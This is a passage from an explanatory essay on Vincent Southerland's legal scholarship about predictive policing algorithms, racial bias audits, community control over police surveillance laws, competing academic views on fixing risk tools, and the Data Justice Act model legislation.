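Southerland thought courts and police were unlikely to stop using the tools immediately, and he did not conclude that they should. He proposed adjusting the data for racial disparities in policing and making vendors and users remove discriminatory effects. He again called for impact assessments. He also wanted to change how the predictions were used. A city could send investment and support to a "hot spot" instead of more officers, and courts could use algorithms to look for bias in their own officials' decisions.

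Even without better data, the hot spot idea has the advantage that a wrong forecast would send a youth program to a neighborhood that needed it less than another did, while a wrong forecast used by police can put somebody in jail. Still, a city that distributed services by arrest records would miss places where people need help but police rarely go.

Southerland called his position a "pragmatic abolitionist ethos." He used "abolition" to mean replacing policing and incarceration over the long term with investment in community welfare, and he said he did not mean ending the criminal legal system immediately. On this view, a reform is worth having if it moves money and authority toward that goal.

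Checking officials' decisions for bias requires knowing the race of the people affected, which many records do not include. Southerland worked on a version of this problem with Aaron Rieke, Mingwei Hsu and Dan Svirsky. In *Imperfect Inferences* (2022), they tested common methods of guessing race, for example from names and addresses. They compared the guesses with the answers of Uber riders who had stated their race and agreed to let researchers use the information.

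Every method misclassified people, but the methods still detected the direction of racial disparities that the authors knew were in the data. A second invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose judges release 80% of white defendants and 60% of Black defendants, the groups are equal in size, and a method misclassifies the race of one person in five in each group. The release rate will be 76% for people labeled white and 64% for people labeled Black. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20, but it still shows a higher release rate for white defendants.

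An auditor could use such guesses to show that a problem exists, but not to decide how to treat any individual. Errors that cluster by neighborhood could distort the result less predictably than those in the example. Uber riders who volunteer their race are also quite unlike people awaiting trial, so a court would need to test the method on its own records.

### Community control over police surveillance

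Southerland turned from prediction to surveillance in his second long article on technology. He began with Digidog, a 70-pound robot dog with cameras that the New York Police Department acquired in August 2020. Officers used it about half a dozen times, including at a public housing building. The department gave it up after videos spread and members of Congress objected. In a draft of the article, *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance Technologies*, Southerland doubted that this would have happened without the mass protests against police violence in the summer of 2020. The city brought the robot back in April 2023, which supports the case for rules that remain in force after public anger fades.

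CCOPS (Community Control Over Police Surveillance) laws are local laws that require public review before police acquire or use surveillance technology. Advocates began campaigning for them in 2016, and more than 20 jurisdictions had passed one by the time Southerland wrote about them. Under a typical law, a police department that wants license plate readers has to explain publicly what they do and how it will use them. The city council then votes on the request, and the department later reports how it has used them.

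A few places add an advisory body of residents, which examines the request first and warns the council of possible harm to civil rights. Southerland focused on these places, studying Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco through public records, news reports and conversations with people who carried out the laws. This kind of study can show how a law goes wrong, but not how much surveillance there would have been without it.

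He found that the laws make police technology more visible, when police comply, and give opponents a formal chance to limit or stop it. But the advisory bodies lack power and the capacity to do their work, and they may not represent the people police watch most. The process can also become a formality that ends in approval. He conceded that, apart from outright bans on particular technologies, there was "scant evidence" that the laws had been central to stopping any.

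New Orleans is a later example of the compliance problem. According to Resheff and colleagues, its police made arrests for two years using live face recognition from cameras run by a private nonprofit, despite a city ordinance that required disclosure and judicial oversight. The practice stopped only after it became public.

Some abolitionists think the laws do harm even when police obey them. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group, argues that oversight creates a bureaucracy for surveillance when the goal should be to dismantle it. Once a council has approved a device, police can answer any complaint by pointing to the vote. Southerland accepted this criticism and linked it to the writer Audre Lorde's warning that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house. The published version of his paper, *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, appeared in the UCLA Law Review in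 2023.

He would still use the laws, because he thinks the result depends on who controls them. He wanted cities to amend the laws and shift power to communities, with the help of people inside the legal system whose interests match those of the people under surveillance. Public defenders would fit that description. He also wanted organizers to use the required disclosures and hearings to provoke public conflict over a technology and build enough support to get rid of it. He compared the law to a ratchet, which allows movement in only one direction.

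Oakland gives this idea some support, since in 2021 the city amended its surveillance ordinance to ban predictive policing. But nothing in a CCOPS law stops a later council from approving a technology that an earlier one refused, and each approval gives the technology the legitimacy that abolitionists fear.

In both articles, Southerland wanted to repurpose something he distrusted, first the algorithm and then the oversight law. His goal was more radical in the 2023 UCLA article. In 2021 he had said that what matters is how people design and use the tools, which implies that a tool could be good. Two years later he was asking how to take surveillance technology away from the police altogether. He also dealt more directly with power in the UCLA article. A vendor told to remove bias from a product still controls the product, whereas a community body that could veto the purchase would not have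 to trust the vendor.

### Scholars who would correct the algorithms

Other scholars think better statistics can solve much of the problem Southerland described. Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* describes a study of New York City arraignments from 2008 to 2013 by the economists Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie. Nearly every fact that a risk tool might use is correlated with race, so leaving race out does not make the tool neutral, because the other factors partly stand in for it.

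Their first solution is to include race when calculating each factor's weight, but ignore it when scoring each defendant. Their second is to learn the weights from data on white defendants only and apply them to everyone. Either change could reduce the number of Black defendants held unnecessarily before trial.

The first method can correct for some biased policing. If police arrest Black people at a uniformly higher rate, the race variable captures the difference and the second step discards it. Bias that varies within a racial group remains, for instance because police concentrate on certain neighborhoods.

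*Reprogramming Fairness*, an article in a Columbia human rights journal, proposes a different standard for sentencing tools, known as equalized odds. Among people who do not reoffend, the tool should wrongly label the same share of each racial group high risk, and among people who do, it should correctly label the same share of each group high risk. But courts usually know about reoffending only from arrests or convictions. If police miss more crime in one group than in another, a tool could appear to meet the standard without actually meeting it. The article models its proposal on affirmative action in university admissions, which became harder to defend legally after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

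Southerland partly agrees with these scholars, since he also calls for adjusted data. He differs from them mainly over how to use a corrected score. They would still use it to help decide whom to detain or how to sentence, while he wants fewer such decisions. Green, in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, goes further and calls the tools a poor way to challenge incarceration, partly because officials still have discretion at many points in their use. The Virginia results fit Green's view better than that of the scholars who would correct the scores, because judges would still have had their own reasons for following or ignoring a fairer score.

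### Eaglin's objection

Jessica Eaglin, a law professor, thinks both sides of this debate miss something. She draws on critical race theory, which studies how law helps create and maintain racial hierarchy. Southerland and Janet Dewart Bell edited *Race, Rights, and Redemption*, a collection of lectures in honor of Derrick Bell, the NYU law professor who helped found critical race theory. The New Press published it and also lists *Carving Out a Humanity* under the same editors. Southerland's article *Toward a Just Future*, in the N.Y.U. Review of Law & Social Change, is about how to anticipate and overcome lasting resistance to reparations.

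In *Racializing Algorithms*, Eaglin argues that people who want to fix risk tools and people who want to abolish them both tend to treat race as a fact that predates the tools, and then debate whether the tools reduce or worsen disparities. She asks instead how the law keeps producing race as a hierarchy. She identifies three assumptions behind the tools' spread: that algorithms are an inevitable reform because human prejudice is too stubborn for humans to overcome unaided, that they place little burden on society, and that race is fixed, which makes inequality look natural.

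The first assumption is a problem for Southerland's Maryland article. When he suggests using algorithms to detect bias in officials, he too relies on a machine to check human prejudice. He has a partial answer, since he would use the results to expose officials, not to excuse them from changing. The criticism applies less to his UCLA article, where he traces policing and prison to slavery and a racial caste system, and so hardly treats racial hierarchy as natural. He also asks there who should hold power over technology.

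Eaglin acknowledges that her own approach may dissatisfy readers looking for a legal fix. A council member voting on license plate readers next week, for example, has to choose yes or no. Eaglin can change how that person thinks about the vote, but Southerland is more useful for deciding how to cast it.

### The Data Justice Act

The Center's largest recent technology project is the Data Justice Act, model legislation that a city, county or state can adapt and pass. It tries to limit surveillance at an earlier stage by restricting the data that governments collect. Southerland is the last of six authors on the 2026 report that presents the Act, but Resheff and colleagues credit the original bill to Elizabeth Daniel Vasquez and Maneka Sinha, who began drafting it more than three years earlier.

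The act would make personal data the property of the person it describes, even when the government holds it lawfully. It would cover police, prosecutors, jails, probation offices, child welfare agencies and contractors acting for them. An agency could use data only for the purpose for which it had legal authority, and would have to tell people when it collected sensitive data such as their location, DNA or associations. A defendant could ask a judge to exclude evidence that came from a violation.

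Several provisions address weaknesses that Southerland had found in CCOPS laws. An independent body would have to approve any surveillance technology before an agency used it, a much stronger power than advising a council. Independent testers would have to check the technology first. No one could face legal consequences based on automated processing, and a human decision-maker and a court could review any algorithmic finding that affected a person's rights.

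The act's breadth will make it difficult to pass. It defines personal data as any information that could be associated with a person or group, which covers most of a police file. It also requires agencies to destroy a defendant's data after an acquittal. That protects the defendant from later searches, but the same camera footage or phone records might help clear someone else. Resheff and colleagues reply that essential evidence would remain available during investigations, but that doesn't help someone police charge after the data is destroyed. They describe the act as a framework that lawmakers can modify, so a legislature could add an exception for evidence that might clear another person.

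The Center now has an initiative that works with cities and states on such legislation, with legal and policy support from a graduate fellow, Shirin Asgari. Terrance Pitts, a senior research fellow, created a related network, the Technology and Racial Justice Collaborative, which links researchers, lawyers, technologists and people with experience of the criminal legal system. Planning for it included more than 100 interviews. Nina Loshkajian, another of the report's authors, took over Pitts's work in November 2024, according to the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024).

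The collaborative launched in the summer of 2024 and tracks state and federal bills on police technology, according to the *Race + Tech* page of the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law. The Center and the Innocence Project have also filed briefs together on license plate readers and on geofence warrants, which let police demand data on every phone near a given place. Southerland oversees this work as faculty director, but his clearest individual contributions are the two law review articles.
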